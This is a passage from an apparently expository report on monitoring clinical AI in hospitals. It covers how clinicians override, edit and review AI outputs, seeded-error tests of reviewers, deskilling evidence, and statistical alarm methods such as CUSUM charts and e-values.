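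Overrides also have several causes. Singh and colleagues list five: the clinician knows something that isn't in the record, disagrees with the advice, lacks the time to act on it, must follow a local protocol, or lacks the skill to carry it out. A nurse practitioner who has never started a patient on a certain heart drug may refer the patient to a cardiologist even though the AI was right to advise prescribing it. A colleague who accepts 95% of recommendations provides almost no information about any one of them. The categories come from the team's work at one company, and the team has not yet reported a test of them.

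Many responses fall between acceptance and rejection. In the primary-care trial of red alerts described earlier, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, clinicians partly followed the advice in 57% of cases and rejected it in 23%. The override rate is therefore 23% or about 81%, depending on whether the hospital counts partial agreement as an override.

Clinicians can have a low overall acceptance rate and still adopt much of a model's harmful advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits at 16 Kenyan clinics where staff wrote their notes first and could then ask a language model for comments. Staff changed something in response in only 38% of visits. The physicians judged 115 of the model's responses potentially harmful, and staff had fully or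 partly adopted the harmful advice in 67 of them (58%). Follow-up found no patient who came to harm. The model's advice also removed or reduced a risk in the original notes in 118 visits, about a fifth of the visits where the notes contained one. The review pooled three months of visits, so it doesn't show whether staff became more or less careful over time.

### Time before signing and unopened records

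Time before signing is most useful for finding drafts that nobody had time to read. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* covers 248 notes with a median length of 168 words, and its estimate of reading time implies a speed of about 240 words a minute. At that speed a typical draft takes 42 seconds to read, so a physician who signs after ten seconds has read about a quarter of it at most. A monitor can estimate the reading time for each draft from its length and count the drafts that staff sign sooner.

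The average review time is less useful. Drafts left open during phone calls raise it, and a gradual fall may only mean that physicians have learned where a scribe tends to go wrong. Still, proper correction takes time. *For the record*, a review of voice tools, cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft.

The hospital can also log whether the reviewer opened the source behind an output, such as the laboratory results behind a risk score or the old letters behind a summary, though opening a file is weak evidence of reading it. How much an unopened source matters depends on the task and on when the reviewer signs. A physician who signs a note straight after the visit remembers the conversation and has little need for the transcript. One who signs 20 notes at the end of the day probably needs it, and someone approving an AI summary of a hospital stay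 they weren't involved in probably needs the original records. The monitor should therefore report unopened sources by task and by the delay between visit and signature.

### What edits to drafts show

Most clinicians edit AI-drafted notes heavily, but usually for reasons other than errors. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 71,173 drafted note sections with the final versions at the University of California, Irvine. The 241 clinicians cut the number of everyday health terms by 28% and clinical terms by 29%, so they were mainly shortening the text. They replaced only about 1% of the deleted everyday terms with clinical equivalents, such as "hypertension" for "high blood pressure".

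The team classified 175 of the 207 clinicians with enough notes as moderate editors. Another 28 largely restructured their drafts, and the other four left the terminology unchanged in every section. Those four are worth a closer look, but the measure counts terms, so it could miss a corrected dose, and a clinician with simple cases and good drafts might have little to change.

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation*, which examined 200 notes, also found that clinicians often condensed and reorganised the drafts. They often shortened, moved or removed details of patients' social circumstances, such as transport problems. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians who had complex cases or faced closer scrutiny from billing staff and lawyers reported putting more effort into correcting errors and restoring missing details.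 Some used the scribe only for the sections they trusted. Edits could therefore fall across the hospital because clinicians have sensibly stopped using the scribe for its weakest sections.

Normal editing also varies between departments. In the emergency-department study, clinicians added a median of 50 words to each note and deleted none, while those in Irvine mostly cut. No single number of edits can serve as an alarm limit for both. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* (Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking override patterns by user group. It makes sense to track edits the same way, comparing each group with its own past.

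The Irvine data span 17 months, but Cho and colleagues report them as a whole, and the other two studies of editing don't show change over time either. Research that follows the same clinicians' edits from month to month is hard to find even in 2026, so it is unclear whether editing normally declines as people get used to a scribe. A hospital that starts logging edits can expect some decline for harmless reasons, so a decline isn't proof of carelessness.

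### Measuring a catch rate with seeded errors

A stronger test is to place known errors among normal outputs and count how many the reviewers catch. The test also needs outputs that experts have confirmed as sound, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. It produces two numbers:

- catch rate = seeded errors corrected or rejected ÷ seeded errors shown
- false-rejection rate = sound outputs wrongly changed or rejected ÷ sound outputs shown

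Suppose reviewers see 50 seeded errors and 150 sound drafts. If they catch 30 of the errors and wrongly change the content of six sound drafts, their catch rate is 60% and their false-rejection rate is 4%. An edit counts as a catch only if it removes the seeded error, and a stylistic change to a sound draft doesn't count as a rejection.

The two rates together can show what kind of change has taken place. Psychologists combine them into a measure of how well someone can tell errors from sound outputs,

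d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-rejection rate),

where z converts a share into the matching value of the standard normal distribution. A d′ of 0 means guessing.

| | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 80% | 5% | 2.5 |
| This year, more lenient | 60% | 1% | 2.6 |
| This year, less able | 60% | 5% | 1.9 |

In both of this year's examples, the catch rate has dropped to 60%. The lenient reviewers can still tell good drafts from bad ones but reject fewer, perhaps because they have come to trust the AI. Telling them about the errors they let through may be enough. The less able reviewers may be tired, rushed or out of practice, and reminding them to be strict would mostly add false rejections.

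The test requires a fair number of seeded errors. A catch rate of 60% measured on 50 errors has a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 percentage points. A hospital needs about 64 seeded errors in each test round to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60% between two rounds, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. That number is feasible for a department but not for one physician.

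### What simulated tests have found

Biro and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2025 with 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and could edit the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one of the 20 dealt with all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

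For each faulty draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians missed the error, and epocrates reports that 35–45% of the 20 sent the draft unedited. So 20–40% of the physicians edited each draft but left the error in. A monitor that treated any edit as a sign of careful reading would have counted their reviews as careful.

The study used only four errors, so a different four might have given a much higher or lower catch rate. More than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, probably a higher share than in many real inboxes, and people tend to miss rare errors more often than common ones. On the other hand, a physician who knows the patient may notice things that a participant in a simulation can't. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live pilots clinicians used few drafts and nearly always had to edit those they used.

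Reviewers also follow wrong advice on tasks they can do correctly alone. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI system's estimate. The AI improved their accuracy overall. But in 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert moved from the correct to the wrong side of a 25% threshold that matters for genetic testing after seeing a wrong AI estimate.

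That 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold in 20% of cases, for example, its advice would have overturned a correct judgement in 35% of them. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Pathologists who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, which is another reason not to use staff surveys to measure oversight.

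*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a mammography experiment that found a larger effect. Researchers gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong suggestions, but it doesn't measure how many errors they let through in practice, because no real product is wrong that often in such obvious ways.

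Omissions by the AI can also mislead reviewers. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, ten British breast-screening readers found a median of 71% of certain cancers when reading alone, but 39% when using an AI system that had failed to mark those cancers. A hospital that tests its reviewers should therefore include deliberate omissions as well as false statements.

These experiments measure how people respond to wrong advice over one or two sittings, so they don't show whether those responses get worse after months of use. To find out, a hospital would have to repeat the test, for example twice a year, with new errors of similar difficulty and some cases under time pressure.

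### Seeding errors in live care

People behave differently in a test, so the most realistic option is to insert deliberate errors into everyday work. Airports do this by adding images of fictional weapons to the X-rays of real bags and telling the screener afterwards. There seems to be no published account of a hospital doing the same to test reviewers of clinical AI, and hospitals have good reasons to be cautious.

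The most serious concern with seeding errors is patient safety. Suppose a hospital seeds an error in 1% of its 600 daily notes and reviewers miss two thirds of them, as in the study by Biro and colleagues. Software would have to remove four seeded errors a day from signed notes, or about 1,460 a year. If it fails once in a thousand times, one or two patients a year are left with a false allergy or a wrong dose in their records. A clinician may also act on an error before the software removes it. Because seeding changes what clinicians see, it is an intervention rather than passive monitoring and needs its own approval.

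Radiology departments can do this more safely by adding fictional patients to the worklist instead of altering a real patient's result. Each fictional case takes a few minutes of a radiologist's time, and staff must be able to cancel any follow-up that the report triggers. The method doesn't work for AI scribes, because a physician would notice a note about a visit that never happened.

Patients have not agreed to let a hospital put deliberate mistakes in their notes, and asking each one would be impractical. Staff can agree to be tested without being told when. That is fairer than secret testing, but people who expect tests read more carefully, so the measured catch rate will probably be too high.

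Physicians who know about the planted errors may mistake a real error for a test and not report it. They may also worry about who sees the results. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that the body that handles negligence claims for England's health service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. A record that a physician signed a faulty draft after eight seconds could become evidence in such a case.

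Individual scores are also too unreliable to justify the surveillance. A physician who catches 80% of errors has a 26% chance of catching three or fewer out of five. If 20 physicians with that catch rate each face five seeded errors a month, about five of them will appear to be failing each month, usually a different group each time. Hospitals should report catch rates only for groups, as with the other records of how staff work, and agree with staff in advance that managers can't use the results for discipline.

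Scribes make enough real errors that a hospital may not need to seed any. In the audit of three commercial scribes described earlier, about a quarter of notes had verified failures. If auditors compare 200 drafts with the recordings, they can expect to find about 50 with errors, then check how many of the signed notes still contain them. This measures the catch rate in ordinary work without deceiving anyone, and the auditors can have the remaining errors corrected. However, it takes a lot of expert time and can't measure the catch rate for rare, dangerous errors, for which simulation is better.

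### Does skill fade with use?

The most widely cited evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

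Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out several weaknesses in the study. It was observational, and it isn't clear whether chance alone decided which patients were examined without AI after the change. The study also doesn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects detection. The patients differed too, though not every difference would explain the result. The share of women fell from 62% to 55%, which should have raised the detection rate because men have more adenomas.

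The number of advanced adenomas per examination didn't change, and doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after. *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, a commentary from CODEX at the University of California, San Francisco, treats the cancer figures as somewhat reassuring but argues that the best performers lost the most. Zhou notes that there were too few examinations to analyse doctors individually, so the claim about the best performers goes beyond the data.

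A larger Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

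| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they used AI was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall to about 23% after AI, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase.

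The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without AI held steady after they began using it, though ordinary gains in experience could have hidden a loss. Sánchez's October 2026 review treats the Polish study as the only direct evidence on lost skill, although the Norwegian trial had already appeared.

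The Polish situation is the relevant one for a hospital that uses AI every day, since its doctors will work without AI only occasionally. To monitor their unaided skill, the hospital needs regular examinations done without AI. Detecting a fall from 28% to 22% takes about 640 of these in each period, which is possible for a large department but not for an individual doctor. One experienced Norwegian doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5% over 476 examinations, and even that difference could be due to chance.

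When the AI helps, patients are worse off if doctors work without it. The less experienced Norwegian doctors would find a polyp in about eight fewer of every 100 examinations. Experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI in that trial, so they could do unaided examinations with little harm to patients. The Polish study also found a loss in this group.

### Can clinician review serve as a safeguard?

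American and European regulators and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, argues that this moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who have neither the time nor the information to take it on. In the article's example, a specialist sees a harmless thyroid cyst on ultrasound, but the AI flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to a needless biopsy, but overriding it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and risking blame if the AI turns out to be right.

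*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) is less pessimistic but similarly warns that reviewers can prevent harm only if they understand when to step in and have the power to do so. A hospital that gives them responsibility without that understanding and power has only an illusion of control.

There is also good evidence that clinicians can work effectively with AI. *For the record* cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. But in a trial of 50 physicians working on difficult written cases, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial didn't test why access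 to the model helped the physicians so little.

Sánchez suggests AI helps most when the clinician can check its output easily. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one. Nobody has tested this directly, though it fits much of the evidence. A doctor who dictated a note knows what it should contain, while checking a reply to a patient may mean searching the chart.

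Clinician review therefore seems to catch some errors but miss others, and a hospital should estimate how many it misses. If 5% of drafts contain an error and reviewers catch a third of those errors, 3.3% of signed notes still contain one. None of these studies supports a safety plan that assumes reviewers catch nearly every error.

The proposed remedies vary in how well they work:

- Training alone is not enough. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and seeded errors in three of six cases still made their reasoning worse. There was no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.
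- Explanations from the AI can increase trust without making it easier to spot errors.
- Clinicians can record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Doing this for every case would remove much of the time saved, but a random 2% would be affordable, and it would show how often the AI overturns a correct judgement.
- Practice with the AI switched off, which UCSF CODEX suggests, may preserve skill, but it lacks a trial.
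- Gaube and colleagues recommend several layers of oversight, so that the clinician who corrects a single output isn't also expected to notice drift. Specialists who look at data from many cases do that.

A hospital can also make it easier for clinicians to reject an output. If accepting takes one click and rejecting takes a written paragraph, clinicians will accept some outputs just to avoid the extra work. Letting them choose a reason for rejection from a short list would reduce that work and give the monitor better data.

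With AI agents, what the reviewer writes after catching an error matters too. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, replayed real hospital admissions and teaching cases to several AI systems and stepped in at the first error. A bare instruction to reconsider fixed 24.8% of the errors, and a detailed correction, giving the right action and the reason, fixed 73.6%. But new, potentially unsafe decisions followed 30.2% of the detailed corrections and 19.7% of the bare instructions. A language model wrote the corrections, so the experiment doesn't show how well corrections from busy clinicians would work. A reviewer who has just fixed one error may not look for the next, so a monitor of agents should sample the steps that follow a correction.

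## Setting alarm thresholds

A hospital that monitors an AI system's inputs, outputs, guardrails and reviewers soon has dozens of signals, all of which vary by chance from day to day. Lower alarm thresholds catch faults earlier but cause more false alarms.

### The false-alarm budget

Suppose a monitor tests 40 signals every day and raises an alarm for any result that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. It will raise 40 × 0.05 = 2 false alarms a day on average, even if every AI system works perfectly. If each takes three hours to investigate, staff will spend about 2,200 hours a year on false alarms, which is more than one full-time job.

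It is better for the people who investigate alarms to first agree on a false-alarm budget, the number of false alarms they can handle in a given period. If they choose one a month, the 40 × 30 = 1,200 tests run in that month should produce one false alarm on average, so each test needs a significance level of 1/1,200, or about 0.0008.

The shares needn't be equal. A hospital could reserve half the budget for the four signals most closely tied to patient harm, such as drug orders that conflict with allergies. Each of those would have a level of about 0.004, and each of the other 36 would have a level of about 0.0005. The total number of false alarms stays the same, but the monitor detects the most dangerous faults sooner.

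Some thresholds fix the number of alarms in advance. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) simulated monitoring two commercial chest X-ray products at two British hospital trusts in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. To find unusual images, they set a cut-off slightly above the 90th percentile of those same images' scores, so nearly one in ten was bound to be flagged, and 78 of 898 were. Most of these had real problems, such as poor positioning, so the flags were useful, but their number couldn't show whether image quality had changed.

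### Why repeated looks raise the false-alarm rate

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the team looks at the data once, after a preset number of cases. Monitoring teams usually look again whenever new cases arrive, and each look is another chance for random variation to cross the threshold. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports a simulation in which 37.6% of studies produced a false positive over 100 looks at accumulating data.

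One hundred tests on separate data would have a 99.4% chance of raising at least one false alarm. The chance is lower with accumulating data because consecutive looks share most of their cases, but it keeps rising with more looks, and monitoring has no planned end. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that a test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm about a stable model if it is repeated for long enough.

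Researchers who watch for side effects of new drugs and vaccines often use alpha spending, which divides the 5% among the planned looks. With 12 monthly looks, the simplest version allows 0.4% for each. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* warns that these methods assume data from earlier looks won't change. Hospital labels often change, for example when a coder corrects a diagnosis, so the team should wait until most corrections are in before testing.

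### Control charts and CUSUM

A control chart is the simplest alarm for a daily signal. The team calculates the signal's mean and standard deviation over a stable reference period, and the monitor raises an alarm when a day's value is more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the values follow a normal distribution, a false alarm occurs once in 370 days on average.

The chart looks at each day separately, so it is slow to detect a small, lasting change. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they become convincing. To detect a rise, the monitor updates one number each day:

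C(today) = max(0, C(yesterday) + z − k),

where z is the number of standard deviations by which today's value exceeds the mean. The allowance k keeps ordinary variation from building up, and is usually half the shift that the team wants to detect. The monitor raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. A second sum with the signs reversed detects falls.

In the invented example below, lactate results are normally missing for 20% of patients, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. On day 5, a fault raises the true rate to about 25%. The team uses k = 0.5 and h = 5.

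| Day | Lactate missing | z | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 23% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 19% | −0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 21% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 25% | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 24% | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 7 | 27% | 1.75 | 2.50 |
| 8 | 23% | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| 9 | 26% | 1.50 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 25% | 1.25 | 4.50 |
| 11 | 26% | 1.50 | 5.50, alarm |

No single day comes close to the control chart's limit of 32%, but the CUSUM raises an alarm on the seventh day of the fault. It also gives a rough date for the start of the fault, because C was last at zero on day 4. The average since then, 25%, estimates the new rate.

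*Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online statistics textbook, gives the average number of observations before an alarm for a CUSUM, again with k = 0.5 and h = 5. With a head start, C begins at half its limit instead of zero.

| Shift in the mean | Control chart | CUSUM | CUSUM with head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 430 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 38 | 29 |
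| 1 standard deviation | 43.9 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the control chart and raises fewer false alarms. The control chart is slightly faster for very large shifts, so many teams run both. Giving the CUSUM a head start is useful just after a repair, when the fault may still be there.

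Even these settings exceed the budget. With 40 daily signals, the control charts would raise a false alarm about every nine days and the CUSUMs about every 12 days. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) describes h = 4 as a common choice, which would mean a false alarm about every four days.

Keeping false alarms to one a month requires widening the control chart's limits to about 3.34 standard deviations. The average time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift then rises from 44 days to about 104. For the CUSUM, a standard approximation gives a limit of about 5.9 and a detection time of about 12 days, only two days longer than under the less strict false-alarm target.

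### Tests that stay valid at every look

A CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, and its threshold controls how often this happens. E-values can instead limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when nothing has changed.

The monitor works like a series of fair bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each new case that the model has got worse. If the model hasn't changed, the stake doesn't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often anyone looks. With the alarm set at 20, forty such monitors would together raise at most two false alarms on average over their whole lifetime, instead of two a day.

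Suppose a sepsis model normally misses 10% of true cases, and the hospital wants to know if that has risen to 20%. The monitor doubles the stake for each missed case (0.20 ÷ 0.10) and multiplies it by 0.89 for each case caught (0.80 ÷ 0.90). If the model still misses 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.89 = 1. If it misses 20%, the stake typically grows by 4.5% per case and reaches 20 after about 70 true cases. The single-look test described earlier needed 69 true cases to detect the same fall in sensitivity.

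The comparison favors the betting method because it assumes that betting begins when the fault does. After 100 cases of normal performance, the stake would typically have shrunk to about 0.03, and a fault that started then would take about 150 cases to detect.

Farran's method therefore starts a new bet with every observation, so that one always begins close to the fault. But all the bets share the original stake, and later ones get less of it. A bet that starts at the 1,000th observation gets about a millionth of the stake, so it has to grow 20-million-fold to set off an alarm by itself.

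Farran tested the method on 10,000 synthetic data streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after it. The table compares the method with ADWIN, a widely used drift detector that lengthens or shortens its comparison window as the data change.

| | Farran's method | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| Streams with a false alarm before the change | 3.8% | 0.9% |
| Average delay, sudden change | 77 observations | 27 |
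| Average delay, gradual change | 189 | 27 |
| Average delay, change that starts small and spreads | 1,919 | 115 |

ADWIN did better than Farran's method on every measure, but its advantage on false alarms might not last on longer streams, where it has no guarantee. Farran's method is guaranteed to keep false alarms below 5% for as long as it runs, but only if the data before the change are stable and independent, which hospital data rarely are.

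In the same test, the Page–Hinkley detector raised a false alarm in 99.6% of streams when run with its software's default settings, so a hospital shouldn't rely on defaults. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) explain in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* that this detector is mathematically a CUSUM. The textbook settings above would have done about as badly, because 2,500 observations is over five times their average of 465 between false alarms. An alarm limit that suits a monitor updated once a day is far too low for one updated after every patient.

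How much delay e-values add depends partly on how often people check the data. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) compared them with the usual methods for interim analyses and found that the difference in power depended on the schedule and reversed under continuous monitoring. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that the guarantee no longer holds if the monitor uses a sliding window of recent data. The researchers instead set their thresholds by simulating data with no change, which controls false alarms only over a fixed period.

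A CUSUM with a limit based on the budget is probably better for daily counts and missing inputs, because it is fast and easy to explain. E-values are more attractive for checks against patients' outcomes, which arrive irregularly and managers will want to look at whenever they suspect a problem.

### Tests on clinical data in 2025 and 2026

No one seems to have published a test of e-values on a clinical AI system in live use. The closest work is *E-valuator* (2025), which applies a related sequential test to the scores that a checking model gives an AI agent's work. It kept false alarms within the chosen limit on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and on the other datasets tested, while some rival methods exceeded the limit on non-medical questions. However, exam questions are much more uniform than hospital work.

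CUSUMs have had more realistic tests. *KAISEN* (2026), a system for checking whether clinical risk models are fair to different groups of patients, tested three alarm limits on models for 16 diseases. Each of the 48 runs per limit had 40 windows of data, with an artificial shift at the twentieth window.

| Limit, in standard deviations | Shifts detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Average windows between false alarms |
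|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 1.5 windows | 59 | 10 |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 2.5 windows | 27 | 21 |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2.9 windows | 11 | 52 |

Doubling the limit removed four-fifths of the false alarms but caused three shifts to be missed and lengthened the delay. If each window covered a day, the highest limit would suit a team monitoring one or two signals, but not 40. If each window covered a month, even the lowest limit might be acceptable for a few signals, with a delay of about six weeks.

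In their British simulation, Luis and colleagues ran a risk-adjusted CUSUM chart on the products' outputs. For every finding, such as an enlarged aorta, they estimated how often the product would report it in a patient of a given age and sex. The chart then added up evidence that the odds of a positive result had doubled or halved. The team simulated 5,000 runs of stable performance for each finding and chose alarm limits that gave each chart a 5% chance of a false alarm.

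Four charts crossed their limits. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that some of these signals may be due to chance, because they didn't correct for the number of charts. Two products with 20 findings each, tested in both directions, would need 80 charts, which would produce four false signals on average. Neither vendor updated its product during the study, and the team didn't check the outputs against diagnoses, so nobody knows whether any signal was real.

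The study also used CUSUMs to track how often readers accepted the AI's results. In a statistical model of all four readers at one trust, estimated agreement rose from about 70% to 83% over ten sessions, but no individual reader's CUSUM crossed its limit. With only 180 cases per reader, a trend may be visible in the group long before it is clear for any one reader.

### Separate tests for data change and performance loss

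Dolin and colleagues propose that hospitals use separate tests for whether the data have changed and whether the model has got worse. The data test starts from the assumption

p(before) = p(now),

meaning that the data have the same distribution in both periods. The performance test starts from the assumption

M(before) − M(now) ≤ τ,

where M is a measure such as sensitivity and τ is the largest drop that the hospital will tolerate. The monitor raises an alarm when the data contradict the assumption strongly enough. If the data have changed, the hospital tests performance. If that has fallen too far, it looks for the patients most affected, collects labels for them and recalibrates the model. The hospital can also test performance against a fixed minimum instead of its earlier level.

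The separation keeps harmless drift from counting as a loss of accuracy, and the performance test allows for chance. Guan and colleagues give a simpler rule, which triggers an alarm whenever measured performance falls more than a set amount below its baseline. If a model's true sensitivity remains at its 90% baseline and the tolerated drop is five percentage points, a month with 20 true cases would trigger a false alarm 13% of the time. Under the proposal by Dolin and colleagues, a measured sensitivity of 80% would trigger an alarm with 400 true cases but not with 100.

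This caution is a disadvantage when labels are scarce. If the model's true sensitivity fell to 70%, the test would detect the drop in only about 39% of months with 20 true cases. Because the test raises an alarm only when there is strong evidence against the model, a small hospital could use a failing model for months. For dangerous uses, it may be safer to require regular evidence that the model still meets its minimum.

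The data test has no tolerance like τ, so in a large hospital it will detect changes that don't matter. If patients' average age rises from 61.0 to 61.5, with a standard deviation of 18 years, comparing two groups of 20,000 patients gives a p-value of about 0.005. Hospital populations are never exactly the same in two periods, so with enough patients the test will nearly always find a change.

Another objection is that if the hospital tests performance only after the inputs change, it will miss pure concept drift. Dolin and colleagues include a test for concept drift in the data stage, but it needs labels, which are scarce. It would be better to test performance on a fixed schedule, whatever the data test finds.

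Dolin and colleagues also assume that cases are independent within each period. Sepsis scores often aren't independent, because a model may score the same patient 50 times during one stay. Dolin and colleagues criticise conformal monitoring, a rival approach, for assuming that the order of cases doesn't matter, but independent cases from a single distribution satisfy that condition. *WATCH* (2025) has since extended conformal monitoring to some situations where order matters.

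The tests compare two fixed periods, so a team that runs them more than once still has to correct for repeated testing. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a continuous version of the performance test. The test calculates a range for the model's error rate that stays valid over time, and raises an alarm when the bottom of that range exceeds the highest plausible baseline rate plus the tolerated increase. In an experiment with increasingly distorted photographs, the version that used labels raised the alarm first.

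### Seasons and weekdays

Many signals vary with the day of the week and the season. Clinicians order fewer laboratory tests at weekends, for example, so a monitor should compare each Sunday with previous Sundays. The same-season reference described earlier works best with several years of data, because any single winter may have been unusual.

Risk adjustment handles some seasonal changes, because the expected rate rises when more elderly patients arrive. Franck and colleagues, and Feng and colleagues, use dynamic control limits, which the software recalculates as cases arrive to keep the false-alarm rate steady when the mix of cases changes. Franck and colleagues' method needs only predictions and outcomes, so it can monitor closed products. They tested it on pictures of animals and vehicles, not on patients.

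*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) offers a way to ignore seasonal changes in how common an outcome is. Each month, its credit-scoring monitor takes the number of defaults as given and checks only whether they occurred among the borrowers the model had ranked as risky. A hospital could do the same with sepsis, so that a winter rise in cases wouldn't by itself cause an alarm. But such a monitor could largely miss the software fault that halved every score, because for low-risk patients that fault looks almost the same as a general rise in sepsis. The hospital would need a separate check on the overall level of risk.

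### Correlated signals

When a laboratory feed fails, ten inputs may go missing at once and set off ten alarms. Correlation between inputs doesn't change the average number of false alarms, but it bunches them, so a team might have a quiet month and then 12 alarms in one morning. The monitor should group alarms that start at about the same time and share a data source, and send one message per group.

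E-values from related signals are easy to combine. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) points out that the average of several e-values is itself a valid e-value, even if they are correlated. A hospital can therefore average the e-values of ten laboratory inputs and raise one alarm when the average reaches 20. A fault in a single input would have to push that input's e-value to about 200 to trigger the alarm, so averaging works best for faults that affect many inputs.

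A team can also limit the false discovery rate, the average share of its alarms that are false. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* describes an e-value method that works regardless of how the signals depend on one another. With 40 signals and a limit of 10%, a signal needs an e-value of at least 400 to raise an alarm on its own, but five signals can raise alarms together if each reaches 80.

### Small numbers and the reference period

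Short reference periods produce unreliable limits, especially for rare events. *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* (Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues, 2026) simulated CUSUMs for counts that averaged 0.1, 1 or 10 per period. With limits calculated in the usual way, false alarms came more often than intended in 40–60% of cases. Longer reference periods reduced the errors, but even 1,000 periods were too few for accurate limits when the count averaged 0.1.

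Suppose staff report an invented examination in an AI-drafted note about once every ten weeks. A 20-week reference period has a 14% chance of containing no reports. If it contains none, the usual calculation would set the limit at zero, and every later report would cause an alarm.

Heidema and colleagues developed a method that widens alarm limits just enough to keep the intended false-alarm rate with high probability. They tested a version that also used expert knowledge. In reports of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne infection, among international travellers from 2017 to 2023, it detected nine major outbreaks with one false alarm. However, wider limits can delay detection.

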